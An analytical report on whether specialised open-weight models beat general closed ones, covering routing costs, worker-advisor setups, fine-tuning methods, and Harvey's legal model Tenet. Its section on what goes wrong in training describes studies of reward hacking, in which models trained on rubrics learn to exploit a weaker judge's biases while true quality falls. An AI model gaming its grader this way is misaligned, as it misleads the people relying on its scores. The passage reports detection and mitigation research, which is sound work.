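Supporters of specialised models reply that the 2023 comparisons were unfair. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch and Google started from a general model weaker than GPT-4, whereas a company today can start from an open model only months behind the best closed one. I think this is mostly right, and it removes what looked like the strongest part of the historical case for general models. Training a model from scratch for one industry looks like a bad idea, but hardly anyone now proposes it. Harvey, for example, abandoned an earlier custom model and built Tenet on K3.

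On quality alone, a specialised model still wins only if its extra training adds more than the gap between its base model and the best general model on that job. Warner and colleagues' figures allow a rough check for Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on a large Qwen3 model. On open-ended medical tasks, the base model had a win rate of 51.6%, medical training raised it to 56.8%, and GPT-5.2 led with 63.9%, so the training closed about two-fifths of the gap. On questions with checkable answers, it closed none of the gap, and the medical version did very slightly worse than its base. The open-ended gap may be overstated, because one of the AI graders was usually GPT-5 mini, from the same developer as GPT-5.2, and Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 noticeably overrated its own answers. Generic medical training is also a weaker test than training on one company's work, where the Bridgewater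 result favoured the specialist.

The kind of task probably matters more than the field. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific diagnoses, but scored 82% on writing management plans, against 96% for the best general models. Li and colleagues' small models also did best on sorting and extraction. A model that scores 95 at sorting headlines leaves little room for improvement, so the next general release can do little more than match it and compete on price. Lambert notes that many companies set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. He also expects the best closed models to keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible, and a specialist would start those jobs at a disadvantage.

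## The case for a division of labour

A company that keeps an open model because it does one job well enough can still pay for the best closed model when harder work comes along. Nathan Lambert expects much of the market to settle into this pattern. In March 2026, on Interconnects, he divided models into three classes:

- Closed frontier models run the strongest agents, for coding and other professional work.
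- Large open models aim at the same work. They fall short on plenty of jobs but do many others well, including some kinds of coding.
- Small open models do repetitive jobs cheaply, and the closed agents call them as tools.

Lambert is keenest on the third class. A frontier agent may do the same small job, such as summarising a file, hundreds of times, and he thinks a small open model could do it up to ten times faster and 100 times more cheaply. A company could run one small model with several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that specialise a model without changing its original parameters. With one adapter for each skill, a single machine could stay busy on many narrow jobs, which would reduce the idle time that Belcak and colleagues conceded was a problem.

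Lambert's third class was more a proposal than a description of the market, since hardly anyone was building such models when he wrote. He had heard requests for them from several companies that build agents, and he thought most existing models for fields such as maths and biology weren't specialised enough.

### The gap that was supposed to widen

Lambert assigned the hardest work to closed models partly because he expected them to pull further ahead. Training on a stronger model's answers had become less useful than practice on tasks called reinforcement learning environments, which a laboratory can keep private. Closed laboratories also control the whole product, from the serving software to the tools. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, April 2026), he added that these laboratories may be able to train directly on feedback from people who use their agents at work.

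In the same post he called it surprising that their much greater computing power had not already given them a growing lead. In July, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he judged that the gap, previously debated as six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. A few days later, in *Open models recap* with Brand, Lambert said he had expected the gap to grow but "it seems like it's going the opposite direction". Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

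Trailing laboratories may catch up partly by buying training material second-hand. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, which trailing laboratories, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of training and the others work out how it did so and catch up. If that is right, a narrow gap in one year is weak evidence about the gap in the next.

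Lambert still thinks public tests make open models look better than they are. He finds open models less robust in long sessions, where he has to restart them more often than Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He expects them to struggle most in law, accounting and healthcare, but admits there is very limited evidence on how open and closed models compare in those fields.

Even a steady lag of a few months between open and closed models is enough for a division of labour, if people with difficult work will pay to avoid it. In June 2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he would pay $2,000 a month for coding agents, and that people who depend on them will always pay for the best. Open models, by contrast, need several companies to host and adapt them, and competition among those companies pushes prices down. He expects the total value created around open models to exceed that of OpenAI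 and Anthropic combined, spread over far more firms, though he offers no calculation for this. In his account, variety as well as difficulty separates the two markets, so closed models should win where one person keeps bringing new problems, and open models where the same task repeats.

If the gap closed altogether, the work could still be divided, but among open models alone. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, said he could get far on much of his work using Kimi K3 as the main agent and GLM, a cheaper open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for the smaller jobs.

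### How routing works and what it costs

If several models share the work, a router has to choose between them for each request. It typically works like this:

1. The router examines the request and compares it with earlier ones for which it has each model's results.
2. It estimates how well each available model would answer and at what price.
3. It sends the request to the cheapest model that seems good enough. The company sets how much quality it is willing to give up for a saving.

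In a variant called a cascade, a small model answers first, and the software passes the request to a larger one if the answer looks poor.

For a router that chooses between a small model and a general one, the expected cost of a request is

C = r + q·s + (1 − q)·g + q·e·(g + d)

Here r is the cost of running the router, s is the cost of an answer from the small model, and g is the cost of one from the general model. The router sends a share q of requests to the small model. The router's error rate, e, is the share of those requests that the small model gets wrong and the general model would have got right. Each such mistake costs g for a second answer from the general model, plus d for finding and fixing the mistake. The formula leaves out requests that both models would get wrong, because the company pays for those either way.

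Suppose an insurer pays 10 cents for an answer from a general model, half a cent for one from a small model and a tenth of a cent for routing. The router sends 80% of requests to the small model, which gets 5% of them wrong. Correcting each mistake takes a dollar of staff time and a new answer from the general model. The expected cost per request is 0.1 cents for routing, 0.4 for the small model, 2 for the general model and 4.4 for mistakes. The total is 6.9 cents, a saving of 31%. Mistakes account for nearly two-thirds of that cost. At an error rate of about 8.5% the saving disappears, even though the small model's answers cost a twentieth as much.

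Sending more requests to the small model also tends to raise the error rate, because the easy requests run out. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, reports a test of this with an older pair of models. Quality fell by no more than 1% when the router sent a fifth of the requests to the smaller model, and by about 4% when it sent two-fifths. When the two models differed more in ability, the drop at two-fifths reached 10.3%.

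*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of test questions. Different models led in different subjects, as routing requires. But the best methods scored almost the same, and several, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did not reliably beat sending every question to the single model with the best average score. The researchers picked that model with hindsight, which a company can't do. Two of the leading methods got only about a quarter right on the questions where the choice of model mattered most, those that three or fewer of 20 small models answered correctly.

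The later *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) did better by training a router with reinforcement learning. The router scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5 alone at 31.6% lower cost. GPT-5 was a year old by then, so the result shows that routing can beat a general model on both score and cost, but not that it beats the newest one.

### A cheap worker with an expensive advisor

Routing assigns a whole request to one model. In the worker-and-advisor arrangement, two models share a single task, and the cheaper one is in charge. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes it as the reverse of the common pattern in which a large model splits up the work and hands pieces to smaller ones. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the technical guide, it runs as follows:

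1. The worker, a cheaper model, takes the whole task, reads the material and uses the tools.
2. When it needs guidance, it calls the advisor in the same way as it would call a search tool.
3. The software sends the advisor a full record of the work so far.
4. The advisor returns a plan or a correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long. It has no tools and doesn't write the final product.
5. The worker carries on with the advice and finishes the task.

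The saving comes from how little the expensive model writes, although the customer still pays for it to read the whole record.

In June 2026 Fireworks AI published a test of this arrangement, carried out with Harvey, in which the open model GLM 5.1 was the worker and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 was the advisor. The test used 100 of the 1,250 long legal assignments in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. On the benchmark's strictest measure, a task passes only if the work meets every criterion that experts have set for it.

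| Arrangement | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as advisor | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned on successful attempts at such tasks, with no advisor | 15 | $84 |

The worker consulted the advisor 0.83 times per task on average, usually while checking its work, and took extra steps in response. Fireworks, which profits when customers choose open models, estimated the costs from list prices.

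The cost difference would remain even if those estimates were off by a good deal, but the quality difference of four tasks in 100 could easily be chance. The last row also complicates the case for an advisor, since fine-tuning alone brought an open model to about the same level as Opus for less than a tenth of the cost.

Fireworks doesn't say how the $368 was divided. But GLM presumably cost at least the $121 it cost when working alone, so Anthropic's share was at most $247, about a quarter of what it earned when Opus did all the work. This division of labour is therefore much worse for a closed laboratory than Lambert's version, in which the closed model runs the agent and uses open models as tools.

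In a follow-up, Fireworks AI had newer models consult the advisor once, at the end. Pass rates rose for both open workers on all three benchmarks, though Fireworks treats the smallest rise, a gain of one legal task, as noise. On a test of command-line work, GLM 5.2 with Opus 4.8 as its advisor roughly matched Opus alone and cost $3.50 per task, compared with $6.61 for Opus.

Fireworks also found that GLM 5.2 solved 58% of a set of software repairs when it reviewed its own work, compared with 59% with no review and 66% with Opus as reviewer. Fireworks concluded that the reviewer has to be a frontier model. The evidence doesn't establish this, because GLM 5.2 was the only open reviewer Fireworks reported, and a stronger open model such as Kimi K3 might have done better. Still, the results give some support to the idea that a small amount of judgement from a frontier model is worth paying for.

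### Open models as a cap on prices

Open models may affect what companies pay even if few companies use them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, writes that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". An insurer that has never run an open model can still point to the price of Kimi K3 when it renews its contract with a closed supplier. If the supplier charges enough more than K3 to justify the trouble of switching, the insurer has a reason to leave. Dubach, in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, makes the same point about customers who never host a model.

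Prices may have a lot of room to fall. Wing VC's *Kimi* (2026), an investor's analysis, estimates that closed laboratories keep more than 80% of what they charge developers after paying to run the models, while companies that serve open models keep 40% to 45%. At those margins, an answer that costs $1 to produce sells for more than $5 from a closed laboratory and about $1.75 from an open-model host. Lambert agrees that strong open models sharply reduce the profits closed laboratories can make, leaving those laboratories less to spend on the next model, but he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

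Open models cap prices only for work they do well enough, so they put little pressure on the price of the hardest work. The cap also depends on competition among hosts. Willison found that most hosts charged $3 for K3, the same as Moonshot, and K3's licence gives Moonshot some influence over the larger hosts. Moonshot can use that influence to keep the cap fairly high. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol for less per input token than K3, which is consistent with a cap, but OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic and might have cut its price anyway.

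### What would count against a division of labour

If general models became cheap enough, routing requests would cost more than it saved. Suppose the insurer's general model fell from 10 cents an answer to 2 cents and nothing else changed. A routed request would then cost about 5 cents, more than twice as much as sending everything to the general model, and routing would save money only with an error rate below about 1.3%. The price cap makes this more likely, since every price cut that open models force on closed ones also reduces the saving from routing. Customers can also lower the cost of a single closed model in other ways. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, says many applications can cut costs without losing quality by reusing text the model has already processed, improving the instructions and adjusting how much effort the model puts in.

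The advisor also becomes less useful as the worker's ability approaches its own, according to Anthropic's guide, which adds that the arrangement suits single questions poorly because there is nothing to plan. General models have also improved since the Fireworks test. Vals AI, which tests models independently, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as passing 27.1% of tasks on Harvey's benchmark by itself. The two tests used different setups, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 18%, but a hybrid from June no longer has a clear advantage in quality.

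Closed models could also divide the work among themselves, leaving none for open models. Anthropic already sells models for both roles, Fable 5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5. The Decoder reports company figures showing that Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as its advisor, reached about 92% of Fable 5's score on a software test for 63% of the cost. When Fable 5 planned the work and Sonnet 5 did it, the pair reached 96% of Fable 5's score on a web research test for 46% of the cost. An open model has to be cheaper or better than Sonnet 5 to be worth adding as the worker.

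Closed suppliers are moving into routing as well. Patience reports that Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, with no open model among the options so far. He argues that whoever makes that choice for a business owns the customer relationship.

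## How an open-weight model is trained for one kind of work

A company that wants an open model to beat Sonnet 5 at some job can improve the model in ways that range from rewriting the instructions, which may take an afternoon, to months of reinforcement learning on more than a hundred of the newest chips. Teams usually begin with the cheap methods, which don't change the weights, and move on when their test results stop improving.

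### Prompting and retrieval

Suppose the insurer wants a model that reads a flood claim and names the policy clause that decides it. The insurer first needs a test, such as a few hundred past claims with the right answers, that is used for nothing else. It then writes a prompt with instructions and a few worked examples, and counts the model's errors on the test.

The next step is retrieval, in which software splits the insurer's policy documents into passages, searches for those that best match the claim and puts them in the prompt. When a policy's wording changes, the insurer replaces the document, and the model uses the new version from the next claim onwards. Information the model memorised in training is harder to update, because it stays in the weights until somebody trains the model again.

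Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passage. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) compares retrieval with fine-tuning for answering questions about Japan's technical standards for rivers and dams. An AI grader scored each model's answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 3. An open model with 20 billion parameters averaged 2.29 by itself and 2.62 with retrieval from a hand-built map of the standards. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 715 questions and answers about the standards, averaged 2.92 without retrieval. On one question about emergency inspections, the search returned irrelevant material and the larger model scored zero.

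But the fine-tuned model was weaker on exact figures. Yasuno examined ten questions closely, and the 20-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning did better on three, all of which asked for details such as a formula, a coefficient or a threshold. That suggests using training to teach a model how to do a job and retrieval to supply the facts it must get exactly right. Yasuno had not yet tested the two together.

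### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with the right responses. In *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, Licardo and Tanković (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters to turn shoppers' messages into commands. It had to convert "Can you delet 12 lip balms for me?" into the action "remove", the product "Lip Balm" and the quantity 12.

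The model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training measures the error on each token of the correct response as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gives "remove" a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.51, and at 0.95 it is 0.05. The training software then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After five passes through 2,700 examples, the share of commands that the shopping model got completely right rose from 82% to 99%.

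The examples can come from people or from the model itself. The fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 in Fireworks AI's advisor test was trained on its own attempts that the grader had approved, with no new handwritten examples. After the training, it passed 15 of 100 legal tasks, up from 11, and met 87.6% of the criteria on average, up from 86.3%.

### LoRA

Training every parameter of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes a huge amount of memory, because the software has to store several extra numbers for each parameter. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) put the size of one saved copy of such a training run at around 28 terabytes. They write for Applied Compute, which trains models for other companies.

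LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it was and learns two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) also multiply BA by a constant that sets the strength of the change. The rank is the number of rows in A, which is also the number of columns in B. A higher rank allows a more complicated change but costs more to train.

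Kimi K3 gives a concrete case. Most of its parameters sit in blocks known as experts, of which it uses 16 for each token. According to Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, an expert takes in 3,584 numbers and works with 3,072 internally, so one of its matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,584 columns. At rank 64 the count is:

| Matrix | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| W (frozen) | 3,072 × 3,584 | 11,010,048 |
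| A (trained) | 64 × 3,584 | 229,376 |
| B (trained) | 3,072 × 64 | 196,608 |
| A and B together | | 425,984 |

LoRA therefore trains 3.9% as many numbers as W contains, but BA can change the matrix's output in only 64 independent directions, compared with up to 3,072 for W.

An adapter for the whole of K3 is still very large. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert has three such matrices, so adapting all of them at rank 64 means training about 105 billion parameters. That is nearly four times the size of the 27-billion-parameter model that Harvey trained on an invented law firm's files.

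Small models can be trained with LoRA on modest hardware. Yasuno trained the 8-billion-parameter model in under half an hour on one consumer graphics card, using a variant called QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at low precision so that the model fits in the card's memory.

### Distillation

Good examples are often scarce, but a stronger model can write them. For the shopping study, a script picked an action, a product and a quantity, and GPT-4.1 wrote a matching customer message, sometimes with typos or slang. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) used two OpenAI models to turn ship-tracking records into 21,543 questions and answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. It answered 75% of their test questions correctly. They say small models can be about as accurate as large ones, but they report no large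 model's score on the same test.

Distillation can also make a model worse. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a community member's attempt to teach an open model to work at a computer's command line. The original model solved 38 of 89 tasks. The developer then trained it on about 1,600 recorded attempts, most of them by closed frontier models. The recordings showed what the stronger models did but not their reasoning. The trained model solved only 25 tasks, with more failed tool calls and more time stuck in loops. A second version, trained on attempts by open models that included the full reasoning, solved 36. These are single runs, and the second version had one hour per task while the original model had three. Still, the first version's loss of 13 tasks is hard to explain by chance, and the developer had chosen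 the training examples with some care.

A model can also learn from its own best work. Harvey and Baseten had the open model GLM-5.2 review the files for company acquisitions, which can run to 80 million tokens per task. The model searches the files and hands parts of the reading to helper agents. With this setup, it met 46.1% of the grading criteria before training and 60.1% after training on its own most thorough attempts, mainly because it learned to hand over more of the reading.

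### Reinforcement learning with a rubric

Imitation works less well when a job takes dozens of steps and each one depends on the last. Fireworks AI, which sells reinforcement learning, says that ideal examples are often not enough to train such agents, which also need to learn from their failures. Others have come to the same view. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) finds that Moonshot, the coding company Cursor and the database company Chroma all start from a strong existing model and then run reinforcement learning inside the harness their customers use.

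Grading is easy in mathematics or programming, where software can check an answer. For a legal memo or a piece of medical advice, teams use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each task. Another AI model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met.

Fireworks saw uneven progress in an early trial that used reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6, with a reward for each legal criterion. The average score started at 0.82, below the untrained model's 0.863, and reached 0.886 at the last of 46 steps. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came in a single step near the end, so the final score warrants some caution.

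### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey published an unusually full account of Tenet's training. The model learned from about 1,750 practice tasks. Mercor and other companies helped Harvey gather work by human experts and correct the synthetic material, and Fireworks worked with Harvey on the training itself. Each task contains a request of about 50 words, written as a partner at a law firm might write it, and a folder in which the important documents sit among less important ones. The rubric has about 50 criteria on average, and hundreds for the largest tasks. Training then ran as a loop:

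1. Eight copies of the model attempt the same task separately. Each searches the folder, reads documents, writes the finished work and stops.
2. The judge, Kimi K2.6, marks each attempt against the rubric. Harvey had compared it with more expensive frontier models and found it the best compromise between quality and efficiency.
3. The software turns the marks into a reward for each attempt and compares the eight rewards.
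4. Once eight tasks are complete, making 64 attempts, the software updates the adapter so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The machines load the new weights and carry on.

The adapter has rank 64 and covers every expert and the other main parts of Kimi K3. Harvey reports 150 updates and more than 10,000 attempts for each round of training, though 150 updates of 64 attempts each would total 9,600. The difference might be attempts that the software discarded as out of date. The work used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours.

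The reward has three parts: the share of criteria met, the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect score. Harvey doesn't give the weights. Suppose that a task has 50 criteria and five issues, that criteria count for 0.6 and issues for 0.3, and that a perfect attempt earns another 0.1. The eight attempts might score like this:

| Attempt | Criteria met | Issues solved | Reward | Relative score |
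|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | +2.02 |
| B | 45 | 4 | 0.78 | +0.75 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 0.72 | +0.40 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| E | 35 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| F | 35 | 2 | 0.54 | −0.63 |
| G | 30 | 2 | 0.48 | −0.98 |
| H | 30 | 1 | 0.42 | −1.33 |

The last column follows the usual formula, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rubric Dropout*:

relative score = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

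The average reward here is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.17. Attempt D met 80% of the criteria, but it hardly changes the model because its reward of 0.66 is close to the average. On an easier task with an average of 0.80, the same reward would make the model less likely to produce similar attempts. Comparing each reward with the task's average lets the model learn from both hard and easy tasks, since it only has to do better than it usually does on that task.

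The formula can also exaggerate small differences. If all eight rewards fell between 0.64 and 0.66, dividing by such a small spread would produce large relative scores. One criterion in this example is worth 0.012, so a single grading error by the judge could decide which attempts the model learned from. Harvey therefore sends nearly tied groups back to the judge. It also slightly favours shorter documents within a group and, among equally good attempts, prefers those that use fewer tokens.

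The attempts take so long that waiting for all of them before each update would leave expensive chips idle. Harvey therefore runs attempts and updates at the same time, so one model may start an attempt and a slightly newer one finish it. SemiAnalysis explains that training tolerates some attempts from older models, but that very old ones damage it. Harvey limits their age. The training method, group-sequence policy optimisation, also adjusts each attempt's influence according to how likely the current model would be to produce it.

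### What goes wrong

A model overfits when it learns its training examples instead of the job, so it keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones. Platt and Nayak gave up on a 24-billion-parameter model because it had memorised patterns in their ship questions without understanding them. The standard protection is to keep some tasks out of training and track the model's score on them. Tenet improved on Harvey's reserved tasks, and Fireworks AI reports gains on two outside legal benchmarks not used in training, one of them run in a different harness. These gains are good evidence that Tenet didn't simply memorise its practice tasks.

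Training for one job can also damage a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues adapted three mixture-of-experts models to mathematics and to sorting users' requests, then tested their general knowledge and how well they followed instructions. Adapting only the experts gave the best average score on the two jobs, 68.6%, and lowered the score on each general test by a little over three points. Adapting only the attention layers, which let a model relate different parts of a text, gave an average of 61.7% and lowered the general knowledge score by 10.4 points.

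Li and colleagues compared an existing training method with one they had redesigned. A Qwen model trained with the existing method was better at sorting requests, scoring 84.0% against 81.8%, but its instruction-following score fell from about 34% to 18%. The redesigned method raised that score slightly. A team that tested only the sorting would choose the existing method and miss the damage. Harvey reports that Tenet kept its knowledge of law, but all the tests it lists concern legal or other professional work, so they give little evidence about other skills, such as programming. This may not matter for a product that only does legal work.

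A model that games its grader is harder to detect, because its reward keeps rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of attempts, but biases don't, so a model can raise its reward by learning what the grader overrates.

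Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using a weaker judge to grade its answers. Every 20 updates, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 updates, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

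Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each update, the same ones for every attempt in a group, so that no trick earns a reward every time. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Late in training, the science model's average score from the stronger judge was 57.4% with half the criteria ignored, compared with 50.4% without the change. The medical model gained only two points.

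A better judge helps more with some problems than with others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that a medical model had just started to satisfy according to its training judge. With a weak judge, three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these passes early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

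Even with the strong judge, frontier models that had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while frontier models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which the model had learned to do. Training had made its answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

This is a reason for some caution about Tenet. Harvey's reward for short documents discourages padding, and its count of legal issues makes it harder to earn points for trivial details. But its evidence on long legal tasks comes from AI graders, mostly using rubrics, rather than from lawyers comparing two finished documents without a checklist. Such a comparison would cost fairly little next to using 150 chips for two months.

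The last common problem is a mismatch between the model in training and the model in use. During reinforcement learning, one system produces the attempts and another recalculates how probable each token was. If the two round numbers differently, the training software responds to the rounding differences. Fireworks says that if the mismatch grows too large, the reward collapses mid-run. Fireworks runs both systems on the same software and uses this as a selling point.

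Feng and Bertoncini found a subtler fault with Kimi K3. To save time, the software that produced the attempts multiplied two sets of weights once and stored the result. Each training update changed the weights but not the stored result, so the model worked with a mixture of old and new numbers. Nothing crashed, but the attempts were wrong. Feng and Bertoncini fixed this by recalculating the result after every update.

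A mismatch can also appear after training, when a company compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Licardo and Tanković's shopping model kept its 99% accuracy when compressed to about five bits per parameter, but in the same format its accuracy fell to 89% at four bits and 60% at three. A company should therefore repeat its tests on the exact version customers will use.

### Adding specialist data earlier

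All of these methods start from a finished model. In 2026, researchers at a company that sells training-data services tested whether it's better to mix in specialist data from the beginning, during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text.

Researchers used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, using general text alone or replacing 0.1% to 5% of it with text from one of the collections. At 5%, a model saw the same specialist text about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the collection in the ordinary way until its predictions of unseen text from the same field stopped improving.

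The models that saw the specialist data early made better predictions in all three fields. The researchers also pretrained a model three times as large on general text alone, fine-tuned it, and measured how much of the larger model's advantage the smaller model could recover.

| Field | Reduction in prediction error | Pretraining needed to match the usual method's best result | Share of the larger model's advantage recovered |
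|---|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 57% as much | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 64% as much | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 71% as much | 23% |

In proofs, the small model overtook the larger one. Mixing specialist text with general text early in training also led to less forgetting. The researchers think the general text stops a model from memorising the specialist text, whereas fine-tuning uses only specialist text and the model starts to overfit after about five passes. Adding some general text to fine-tuning helped, but less.

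The reductions in error look small, but they came with gains of up to six percentage points on a multiple-choice mathematics test. The benefit depends on having enough data. With only 3 million tokens of music, early mixing made results worse in longer training runs, because the model saw the same pieces too often. With 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better.

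The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a larger model costs less at first, but pretraining a smaller one with specialist text costs less in the end because the smaller model is cheaper to run. They estimate that the smaller model makes up its extra pretraining cost after about a trillion tokens of use, which would take the insurer, at a billion tokens a month, 83 years. The finding therefore matters mostly to companies with enormous volumes and to the laboratories that pretrain models. A laboratory can add specialist text during pretraining, when it helps most, but a company that downloads Kimi K3 gets a model that is already pretrained. The experiment used very small models and no reinforcement learning, so it is weaker evidence about a model like Tenet, which was trained mainly by that method.

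### Reading claims that a small model beats a large one

Researchers often report that a small fine-tuned model matches or beats a much larger general one. Before relying on such a result, it helps to check how old the general model was, how much guidance its prompt gave, and how closely the test resembles the small model's training data.

Comparisons between specialised and general models go out of date quickly because general models improve so fast. Licardo and Tanković cite a 2024 report in which more than 200 small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 on particular tasks. GPT-4 was already a year old then, and nobody choosing a model in December 2026 is considering it. The small models may still be good enough for those tasks, but the report no longer shows that they are better than the general models now available.

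The weakness of the shopping study is its test, not the age of the general model. GPT-4.1 got all 100 test questions right and the tuned model got 99, so a newer general model could not have beaten GPT-4.1's score. GPT-4.1 wrote the customers' messages for the training examples, and the researchers built the test examples in the same way, so the tuned model faced the same kinds of typos and slang it had been trained on. GPT-4.1 was probably also interpreting messages it had written itself. An open model with 3 billion parameters scored 96 without tuning, which suggests that the test was easy, and the cheapest GPT-4.1 model matched the tuned model's 99. Licardo and Tanković acknowledge that synthetic messages may not capture how real shoppers write.

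Yasuno's river study uses a harder test but compares the tuned model with a weaker general model. The general model was larger than the tuned one, but it was still an open model that could run on a single graphics card, because Yasuno wanted something that works offline at secure sites. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show how the tuned model would do against a frontier model. The search gave the larger model at most 2,000 characters of context for each question, though current models can read whole volumes. Without the search, the larger model also scored zero three times, and in the cases Yasuno describes, this was because it got stuck repeating a phrase. Full marks on those three questions would close only 0.09 of the 0.63-point gap, so most of the gap has some other cause.

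Yasuno limited the similarity between training and test by writing the test questions by hand and removing any that were too close to the training questions. But the grader gave top marks to answers that correctly cited details such as standard names and chapter numbers, and about 30% of the training examples came from facts about which chapters each standard contains. The tuned model may have learned the style of answer that earns top marks in addition to the engineering.

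A fairer test of either model would use real requests that arrived after the training data was collected, and compare it with a current general model given the same documents and a carefully written prompt. A dam operator should probably run this test, though a shop might reasonably skip it for a model that only adds and removes lip balm.

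## Law: whether a specialised model's lead lasts

Harvey has specialised two models for law. It made the first with OpenAI in 2024, and within about a year general models were beating Harvey's system on Harvey's own test. Harvey released the second, Tenet, as a research preview in August 2026, and stronger general models have come out since. It is harder to judge whether Tenet's lead has lasted, mostly because Harvey hasn't made the model available for others to test.

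### The custom model of 2024

Harvey wanted a tool that could take a client's question, find the relevant court decisions and answer with citations. It first tried fine-tuning a general model and using retrieval, according to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*. Winston Weinberg, a lawyer and Harvey's co-founder, said retrieval could handle simple questions, but that finding case law to support an argument, as lawyers do, is much harder. Harvey and OpenAI then trained a custom version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with decisions from Delaware and later adding the rest of the United States.

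Harvey showed lawyers at 10 of the largest law firms pairs of answers to the same question, one from the custom model and one from GPT-4. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answer 97% of the time. Weinberg said this was usually because the answer was longer, more complete and covered more of the relevant decisions. He also said the model didn't invent cases, a problem Harvey had built it partly to prevent.

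OpenAI doesn't give the number of comparisons or say whether GPT-4 could search case law during the test. If it couldn't, the result mainly shows that lawyers like answers that draw on court decisions, and it leaves open whether a model has to be trained on those decisions or could look them up.

At the time, Harvey's founders called the partnership with OpenAI a key step towards selling to more customers and planned to add other countries' law, according to LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024). In the OpenAI story, Gabe Pereyra, the other founder, advised startups to choose problems hard enough that better models wouldn't solve them "as a side effect".

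### How general models caught up

In August 2024 Harvey published a test called BigLaw Bench. Its lawyers started from time entries, the records lawyers keep of the work they bill to clients, and turned them into tasks such as drafting a board resolution or finding contradictions between trial documents. Each task has its own list of things a good answer must contain, worth different numbers of points, and a list of faults that cost points. The score is

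(points earned − points lost) ÷ points available

So if a task offers 20 points, and an answer earns 16 but loses 2 for an invented clause, it scores 70%. Harvey interprets the score as the share of a lawyer's finished work that the model has done. In Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its proprietary models averaged 74%, ahead of every general model it tested. Harvey later put the general models of that time at about 60%.

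Harvey didn't say which proprietary models these were, or whether they included the case-law model. Case-law research made up only 8.5% of the litigation tasks, so that model alone could hardly have produced the lead.

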